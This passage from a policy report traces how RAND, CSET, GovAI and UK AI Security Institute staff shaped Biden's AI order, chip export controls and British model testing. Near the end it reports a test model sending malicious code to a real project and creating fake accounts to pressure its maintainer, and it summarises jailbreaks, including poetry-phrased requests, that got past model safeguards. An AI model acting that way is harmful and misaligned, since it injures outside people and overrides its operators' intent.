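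Congress also questioned the part of the government that would carry out the order. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties, led by the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, asked how the new US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would award research money and who would oversee it. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) treated this as a question about transparency. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected it to RAND, reporting that the committee worried about how research from groups like RAND might affect the institute's work. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, to write the testing guidance on which companies' reports would depend, so NIST's advisers could influence what the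 government learned.

### How much difference RAND made

Matheny and Alstott had left the White House only a year or so earlier. They probably knew the officials working on AI, and they knew how to write something those officials could use, so neither needed a fellowship. Horizon fellows acquire the same knowledge through ten weeks of training and a year in an office.

The administration could have found the idea for the rule without RAND. GovAI had sent it to the White House in writing, in response to the administration's own request, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had published the threshold. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for something stricter. The administration was already preparing an order on AI, and if it had read the submissions it received, it could well have required reports from the largest developers without RAND's involvement.

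RAND's drafts are more likely to have affected the details, such as the legal basis, the exact threshold and perhaps the special rule for biological models, a subject Alstott had worked on for years. Those details matter because a threshold of 10^25 would have covered many more models, and companies might have refused to report under a weaker legal basis. But no public document shows which words came from RAND. Cruz asked for every document RAND had given the federal government since January 2021 and a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*. An early RAND draft containing the 10^23 threshold would be strong evidence of influence, since that figure had no obvious published source.

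### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the order's general reporting threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two publicly available models had probably crossed it by April 2025, and forecasts 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028. The reporting duty therefore ended at about the time it would have begun to cover models in public use.

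*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that governments can run a compute-based reporting system, though it notes that nobody tested the system against companies trying to evade it. That seems generous, since the rule applied to so few models. Compute-based reporting still has supporters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, and that regulators might later have to approve each run in advance. Under that plan, a reporting rule like Biden's would be the first step towards the licensing that Alstott had wanted.

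In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned, in a passage Cruz quoted in his letter, that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. Congress had received Alstott's licensing proposal a year earlier, six months before the order, and had not acted on it.

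## Export controls on AI chips

Biden's restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are still in force in amended form, unlike the reporting rule. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and can refuse licences. On 7 October 2022, BIS announced controls on the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had been writing about such controls since 2019, and some former CSET staff worked in the White House by the time of the rule.

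### What CSET recommended

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography machines, which use light to print patterns on silicon and are needed to make advanced chips, as the main choke-point in China's supply of AI chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan sold the types that matter most for chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Saif Khan, who had studied physics and worked in intellectual property law, thought China very unlikely to build a competitive industry within a decade. He did not yet recommend controls, because they would cost equipment makers money and might provoke China to retaliate. His acknowledgements thank Jeff Alstott, who later joined RAND.

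Four months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) did recommend controls in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse most export licences for chipmaking machines. They estimated that this would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent after adjusting for how advanced the chips are. But they also wanted democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, and to refuse them only to the military and the surveillance apparatus. If Chinese companies could buy good chips abroad, they would have less reason to buy from Chinese factories, and China would stay dependent on imports.

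In January 2021, the month Biden took office, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) set out a sequence of choices for officials, starting with which chipmaking machines to withhold from China. Smaller transistors make computing cheaper, so if the United States and its allies withheld the machines for chips of 16 nanometres and below, the chips China could still make would cost about five times as much as the best ones for the same computing. A 45-nanometre cut-off would raise that to 25 times, but it would put at risk a Chinese equipment market that Khan projected at $9.6 billion for 2021, compared with $1.1 billion for the narrower cut-off.

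Khan again wanted civilian sales of finished chips to continue. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while China's government spent about $15 billion a year subsidising its own industry. He warned that broad limits on chip sales "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

One short passage in the 2021 brief dealt more directly with AI safety. Khan proposed that sellers report who was buying AI chips in countries of concern, and how many, so that governments could cut off anyone developing AI unsafely or unethically. He worried about a race in which developers neglected the safety of advanced systems. He also noticed that a Chinese company could avoid chip controls by renting the same chips from a foreign cloud provider, since no chips would be exported, and suggested making cloud companies check the identity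 of their largest customers.

### What the rule adopted

The table compares CSET's recommendations with the rule. Its last column is based on summaries by Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) officials, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2022) and Ambrose (2022) in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*.

| Subject | CSET's recommendations, 2019–2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
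| Chipmaking machines | Refuse most licences, together with Japan and the Netherlands | Licences for machines going to advanced Chinese factories, by the United States alone |
| Advanced AI chips | Keep selling for civilian use; refuse military, surveillance and supercomputing buyers | Licences for all buyers in China |
| Chips that foreign factories make with US tools | Control them if allies will not cooperate | New rules to control them |
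| Help for Chinese factories | Restrict technical data, partly to prevent repairs | Licences for US citizens and green card holders who help advanced factories |
| Renting chips through the cloud | Check large customers, and license some | Nothing |
| Unsafe AI development | Report chip sales; cut off unsafe developers | Nothing |

The rule resembles CSET's plan for controlling chipmaking machines. For logic chips, which do calculations, BIS set the cut-off at 16 or 14 nanometres, a range in which Khan had expected controls to work well for years. This similarity is weak evidence that BIS copied the plan, because chipmakers changed the structure of their transistors at about that size, which made it a natural cut-off.

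On finished chips, BIS did what Khan had advised against. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the policy blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to any customer in China. CSET's own later research gave a reason for the change, since a control on military buyers does little if the government can't tell who they are. Its analysts identified 97 AI chips that suppliers had sold to the Chinese military and found that probably none of the sales would have needed a licence under the rules of the time. The military bought through intermediaries, and none of the seven vendors was on a US blacklist.

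The decision to restrict finished chips is still disputed. The Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. The think tank ITIF (2025) objected that the restriction would speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Khan and Flynn gave much the same reason in 2020 for selling chips to China. By contrast, CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* argues that without the chip controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China.

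According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2022), BIS justified the rule as a way to limit China's ability to buy or make chips for military uses, and pointed to China's rapid progress in supercomputing.

### From CSET to the White House

Tarun Chhabra co-wrote a paper for CSET in February 2020 on working with allies on AI. Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of an event held a week before the rule came out, lists him as senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET senior fellow, became the council's director for technology and national security and later Biden's special adviser on AI, according to the host's introduction in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had also moved from CSET to the council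 before he joined RAND. Khan worked at the council and later the Commerce Department, though his part in the 2022 rule is not public.

In these posts, CSET's former staff had far more opportunity to influence policy than any Horizon fellow has had. A senior director can call meetings between departments and argue with the officials who write the rule, while a fellow usually has to rely on a superior to do this. None of the four relied on Horizon, whose first class started in 2022.

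The rule, however, departed from CSET's published advice on whether to keep selling chips, the biggest commercial question. If former CSET staff had entered government to carry out its recommendations, they either lost that argument or changed their minds. They may instead have contributed detailed knowledge of which machines China could not replace. Any official could have read this in CSET's briefs, but the 2021 brief covers dozens of tools, materials and transistor sizes in dense detail, and someone who had spent years on the subject would find it much easier to turn into legal definitions.

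### Why officials wanted the controls anyway

Both parties had their own reasons for restricting China's access to chips. In May 2019, seven months before Khan's first brief, the Trump administration blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In 2020 it stopped Huawei from buying chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. BIS used the same legal method in the 2022 rule. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, compared the new controls with the campaign against Huawei and found them far wider because they affected dozens of Chinese companies. By 2019 the Dutch government had also decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machines to China. Khan and Flynn welcomed that decision as a start on their own proposal, so part of the policy was in place before they recommended it.

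Ambrose's article describes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the 2022 controls. In a September 2022 speech quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Sullivan abandoned the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors and said that in fields such as advanced chips, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told ChinaTalk that the speech transformed thinking about what national security means for export controls. Sullivan's aim explains the ban on selling chips better than CSET's papers do, because a country that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to sell its best chips to a rival. Chhabra and Buchanan worked for Sullivan and may have helped form this view.

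The law firm MassPoint notes that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, also recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a member, so the commission's advice was not independent of CSET. The conservative think tank American Compass, which is further from the AI safety network, argued from "America First" principles for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, a stricter position than Khan's.

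People worried about catastrophic risk and people worried about China's military can support the same control, so support alone doesn't show why someone backs it. The design of the controls is better evidence, because they depend on where the buyer is, while a policy aimed mainly at unsafe AI would depend on how a developer behaves and would cover American companies too. Khan's proposal to cut off unsafe developers partly took that approach, and BIS left it out. National security officials got the parts of the CSET programme that suited them.

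### Horizon fellows and chip policy

The Washington Examiner found two Horizon fellows whose profiles on the institute's website mention export controls. One worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where her work included "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, went to BIS and researched whether export controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology, presumably including the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Both received offers to stay in government.

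Neither fellow could have started the policy. Their posts do not match any in Horizon's first class, so both probably arrived after October 2022, by which time the main question was how to enforce and update the controls. The House committee oversees export controls, so any capable aide there would have had to work on them.

The fellow at BIS is the more interesting case, because the agency writes the export rules and the fellow's research concerned a risk that AI safety researchers care about. But no public rule or decision can be traced to that research. It may have influenced how officials think, which would be hard to see from outside.

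Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". That is probably true of their assignments, but it leaves out that fellows have a choice of host.

### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, a chip bill, in August 2025, after hosting a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office and the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted letters about Nvidia's relationship with China that raised concerns about the company's alleged role in exploiting gaps in the export rules.

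Banks hosted a fellow before introducing the bill, but that does not show that the fellow shaped it. Banks sits on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and calls the contest over AI part of a second cold war with China, so he had reason to write such a bill with his permanent staff. Warren's staff were working on the same subject. The Washington Examiner did not report whether the fellow was still in the office when staff drafted the bill, or what the fellow wrote. Banks's office did not answer the newspaper's question about the fellow's part, which is not evidence either way.

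The bill's content also fits Banks's politics better than it fits AI safety. According to his office's *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), it would give American customers a right of first refusal whenever a company applied for a licence to export advanced chips to China or another adversary. It would do nothing to make American AI companies more careful, and might help them get more chips.

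The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. Senator Banks also introduced it as a separate bill on 6 November. *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025) lists two Republicans and three Democrats as original cosponsors, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer.

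Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later claimed that the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him. If he is right, Nvidia spent about as much on one bill as 38 Horizon fellows would earn in a year at the standard salary of $130,000.

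The Commerce Department may have adopted some of the bill through regulation. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks (2026) said that the department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into its rules on exporting the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips. He had an interest in claiming success, but he also said that Congress still needed to put the policy into law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reported him making that argument the same day.

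### The controls in December 2026

BIS has updated the controls several times since 2022, partly to close gaps that companies had found. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. In December 2026 the United States still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, although Nvidia had stopped selling the chips there. The United States did not allow sales to China of Blackwell chips, the next generation.

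The most recent rule, from November 2026, deals with a problem that Khan described almost six years earlier. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule tightens control over chips going to third-party data centres abroad, where Chinese companies could use them remotely. Khan wanted cloud providers to check their customers, while the Commerce Department chose to control the sale of the chips. The problem was well known in Washington by 2026, so officials may not have learned of it from Khan.

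Smuggling is another gap in the controls. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and Warren, the senior Democrat, both opened with national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

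Shortly before the hearing, Scott had agreed to attach three chip bills to the new defence bill, which Faisal expected congressional leaders to release within days. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, but none was yet law:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block other licences |
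| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron |

Banks had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in late April 2026, and Warren again cosponsored it, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The bill is stricter than the GAIN AI Act, which would have let companies export chips once American customers had declined them. At the hearing Banks accused Huang of now supporting a measure that Nvidia had paid to defeat a year earlier. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

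The MATCH Act is the closest of the three to CSET's original advice. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. Khan and Flynn had asked in 2020 for joint action with the Dutch and Japanese governments on the same kinds of machines. Khan had also wanted to stop foreign companies from repairing equipment China already owned. During negotiations, legislators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML and others get American permission to do so.

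## Researchers inside the UK government

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government created the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside a government department, and hired AI safety researchers to work in it. This was a more direct route into government than the one taken by several of the people behind the US chip controls, who had moved into the White House from a Georgetown think tank. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The state employs most of the researchers, but a few came on secondment from other organisations, which continued to employ them. Donor-funded fellowships like Horizon's have played little part.

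### Who came, and on what terms

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants, he found one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI models, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his PhD in April to advise the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of the government's investment in AI safety.

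Hogarth tracked recruitment by adding up his researchers' years of experience with advanced AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This is a crude measure, since a professor with 15 years of experience counts as much as five people with three years each. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers, carries a simpler figure that a minister gave while the taskforce was recruiting: 14 researchers. There were 23 by February 2024 and more than 30 that May. These are the main researchers Hogarth named in his reports up to February 2024:

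| Researcher | Came from | Arrangement | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Kept his university post | Research director |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Stayed about six months | Helped plan the research programme |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | Secondment | Tests of AI's social effects |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Joined October 2023 | Safety protocols and governance |
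| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | Announced October 2023; role ended by February 2024 | Social harms |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Joined February 2024 | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Joined February 2024 | Research director for societal impacts |

Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce also worked with outside groups such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems for dangerous abilities before their release, and a RAND team that included Jeff Alstott. The second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), in October, listed 11 partners, among them Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might deceive the people who train them.

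The recruits were subject to the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules and the civil service's rules on jobs taken after leaving. Some answered public adverts. Computer Weekly noted that the taskforce was advertising on LinkedIn for a senior research engineer. Hogarth admitted that he couldn't match the pay at AI companies and hoped to "compete on mission" instead. By 2026 staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, about $195,000, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is about 50% more than the standard Horizon salary for 2027, but far less than the multimillion-dollar packages many staff had given up. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty".

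In their first months, the researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that by February 2024 they were testing companies' models before release. In May they published their first results, from tests of models already in public use. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, defeated the safeguards. The researchers also released their testing software, Inspect, publicly and ran the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety involving 30 countries.

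Hogarth wrote these reports partly to attract recruits, so they are a poor guide to what went wrong. They do show that a government with money and the prime minister's backing could assemble a working research team in less than a year. Horizon's first class was smaller, and most of its members went to think tanks.

### The fellowships Britain did have

Britain also ran several formal fellowships in these years, but it did not design any of them to bring in safety research. The table compares them with direct hiring by the institute.

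| Scheme | Who pays | What participants do | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring by the institute | The government | Test advanced AI models and study their risks | Yes, this is the job |
| Number 10 innovation fellowships | The government | Build data and software tools for public services | Not a purpose of the scheme |
| Research council policy fellowships | Public research funds | Work with a department on a policy question, as academics | Only if a department asks for it |
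| Open-Source AI Fellowship | Meta, through the Alan Turing Institute | Build openly available AI tools for government | Not a purpose of the scheme |

The Open-Source AI Fellowship, which the government announced in 2025, is the closest of these to the programmes that Politico criticised in Washington. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to pay for the fellows. Meta published openly available models, so it had an interest in departments using such models. But the fellows' job was to write software, so Meta had less chance to influence regulation than a company that pays for a senator's adviser on AI law.

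Some British "policy fellowships" send officials to universities rather than researchers into government. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes a 2025 scheme in which Imperial College London helped 20 civil servants learn about AI. Adam Beaumont, an intelligence official who later became interim director of the AI Security Institute, became a policy fellow at a Cambridge University centre in August 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Such schemes may help officials read research critically, but they don't bring researchers into the meetings where officials make decisions.

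### Jade Leung and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Jade Leung's career links the research literature to the prime minister's office more directly than any fellow's. She helped found GovAI, then based at Oxford, and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She also wrote her doctoral thesis on AI governance. From 2021 to 2023 she worked at OpenAI, where she became governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She joined the taskforce in October 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024.

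In August 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made Leung his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and kept her post at the institute, according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and is now vice-chair of the institute and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

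Leung also wrote about some of the ideas she later worked on in government. Her profile on GovAI's website lists two 2023 papers among her main publications. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out before Biden's executive order, discusses registration and reporting, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* discusses testing AI models for the ability to cause very serious harm. The institute mainly does this kind of testing.

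The dates limit how much credit Leung can have for this. AI companies promised the government access to their models in June 2023, and the taskforce was already describing model testing as its core work in September, a month before she arrived. Officials could have got the idea from her papers, from ARC Evals or from the company executives who met Sunak that spring. She more likely influenced how the testing was done. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's research capability. Such announcements are generous, but the claim is plausible because she was the institute's chief technology officer for more than two years.

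As the prime minister's adviser, Leung had a much broader job. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office also credits her with work on an AI agreement with Ukraine and on AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres built faster. A safety researcher who reaches the top of government seems to spend much of her time on the prime minister's priorities, as fellows do on those of their host offices. She can also raise safety with him directly, which a fellow usually can't.

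Rajkumar was much earlier in his career but may have made more difference to the institute's existence. He joined the department before Hogarth, and they did the first hiring together in July 2023. Without him, Hogarth would have had no one in the department who knew the field to help him recruit AI researchers. Donelan might well have found another PhD student, but probably not one who had already spent two months learning how the department worked.

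GovAI has continued to train people for this kind of career. Its three-month seasonal fellowships give each participant a supervised research project, and 36 people took part in London between January and April 2026, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Fellows have no host office in government, so they influence policy only if officials read their work or if they later take official jobs. GovAI also sends its papers directly to governments. In 2023 it surveyed experts on how the leading AI companies should manage risk and shared the results widely with policymakers in the EU and UK, according to its annual report. An official that year could therefore have learned GovAI's ideas from a report or from Leung.

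People also leave government for non-profits. GovInsider interviewed Peter Wallich for *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He was a senior adviser on AI risk at the institute and now develops programmes for safety researchers at Constellation, an American non-profit. People like him can tell researchers what officials need.

### The British press and the rules on interests

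The British press had begun to worry about effective altruism before Hogarth's appointment. In April 2023, after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, the left-wing outlet Novara Media published the opinion piece *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023). Politico later reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda, in a story separate from its American series. The story raised particular concerns about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit behind ARC Evals.

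Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) made the most detailed accusations. The article, published on 30 October, two days before the summit, was based on work by the campaigning non-profit The Citizens and concentrated on four people. Matt Clifford's investment company had raised money from the founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received millions of dollars from Google. Krueger had helped find an Open Philanthropy grant for the same institute and had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, though the reporters did not explain whether that was pay or research funding. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, his employer at the time.

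These ties were real, but the Byline Times article exaggerated their influence over the taskforce. Clifford, Bengio and Christiano sat on its advisory board but did not run its research. The article did not mention the other four board members, who were the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a family doctor. It also described effective altruism as centred on "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, which is only one strand of the movement.

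The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) made a stronger case on subject matter, complaining that present harms such as biased algorithms and election disinformation hardly figured in the summit. Critics also objected to the short guest list and gloomy focus, although Gill's comment for the Institute for Government think tank, *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, credited Sunak with trying to lead. The taskforce did include harm to society in its demonstrations, and it hired Chowdhury, an expert on the subject, but she left within about three months. The institute's priorities in 2026 were cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. It has published a large study in the journal Science of how chatbots change political opinions, which covers one of the harms The Citizens cared about, but bias and monopoly are not among its main subjects.

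The available accounts suggest that AI company leaders prompted Sunak to worry about catastrophic risk, before he had a staff of safety researchers. He met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in May 2023, and later told The New York Times that they said the pace of progress had surprised even them. New Statesman (2026) adds that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. Both accounts come long after the event, and a politician may prefer to remember being persuaded by famous executives rather than by an internal memo.

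In June 2023 the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would sell his holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them. That autumn, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told a parliamentary committee that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the agreed measures. She refused to publish it because it was commercially sensitive, and offered a summary instead. The department did not reply when Byline Times later asked what its conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

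More detail came out only in October 2024, sixteen months after the appointment, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). He had agreed to sell the holdings that conflicted with his job, which were in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. This cost him a great deal, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to perhaps $900 billion by mid-2026. A stake worth £100,000 at the first price would be worth £22.5 million at the second, less the dilution from any new shares issued in between.

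The rules suit a case like Hogarth's, where someone owns shares that official decisions could affect. Under the government's code, members of public boards must declare private interests, financial or otherwise, that might conflict with their duties, including those of close relatives. Nobody would normally declare a moral philosophy, and a rule requiring it would be hard to enforce fairly. So the government could settle the press's complaint about financial interests, but it had no procedure for the complaint about effective altruist beliefs.

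By 2026 the concern had shifted to officials who leave for AI companies. Clifford, who had helped set up the taskforce and later advised Starmer on AI, took a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

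Sunak also became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The official vetting letter, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, records that he had met the company once, at a round table, and that nothing suggested he had made decisions in office with the job in mind. Such a letter can check meetings and decisions, but not whether the prospect of these jobs makes officials more lenient with the companies. That worry applies to officials who criticise Anthropic as well as those who admire it.

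### What researchers could do as state employees

Working for the state gave researchers three things that are hard to get elsewhere: wide access to unreleased models, contact with the intelligence services, and ministers who use their results. Access is the least distinctive, because ARC Evals had some as a small non-profit, though the government has had much more. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model for fear that people would use it for hacking, and the British institute was the only government body outside the United States allowed to test it. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

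Companies have also let the institute attack their safeguards and have used the results. On 6 October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described such work with the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In spring 2026 the institute's team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the flaws and then report back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. University researchers find gaps too, but they usually have to work on models the public can already use. A group in Italy got bomb-making instructions by writing requests as poetry.

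The link to intelligence agencies matters most for weapons and cyberattacks. The institute's staff include people from those agencies, and it shares some results only with selected government bodies and companies. This helps when publication could do harm, as with research on how to make anthrax. It also means that outsiders can't check much of the work, which is a loss for research meant to give the public an independent view of the companies.

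Some of the published measurements have reached ministers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) cited the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Outside researchers could have made the same measurement, but a minister can use a figure from his own institute without worrying about who paid for it. The institute's tests also put two recent openly available Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, whereas open models were 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. The size of that gap helps the government judge how long it has to prepare for a new kind of attack.

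Government researchers can also cause accidents. Narayan's statement listed the institute among the organisations whose AI agents had recently done things their operators did not intend. In a July 2026 test, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards turned off, and the model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its own investigation in October and reported that no harm had resulted. Testing dangerous abilities in realistic conditions is part of the institute's value, but it risks accidents like this one.

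Researchers in the institute still have no power to compel companies. They don't learn how companies train their models, and their access to companies is voluntary. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wanted statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting.

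*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Leung co-wrote, had proposed something similar. Britain took up testing, which ministers could start by hiring people and asking companies to cooperate. It has not enacted reporting duties, which need an act of Parliament, although one of the paper's authors advised the prime minister for a year. The institute still communicates directly with the top of government. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to Starmer's successor on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Downing Street published the next day.

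## The AI Rapid Response Fellowship and the government's own hiring schemes

In June 2026 the Trump administration gave federal agencies urgent AI security tasks, and several of those agencies had almost nobody who understood AI. That month the Horizon Institute launched a faster program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, because its main fellowship takes most of a year to place an applicant. The government was already trying to hire technologists directly, without help from philanthropists.

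### What prompted the emergency programme

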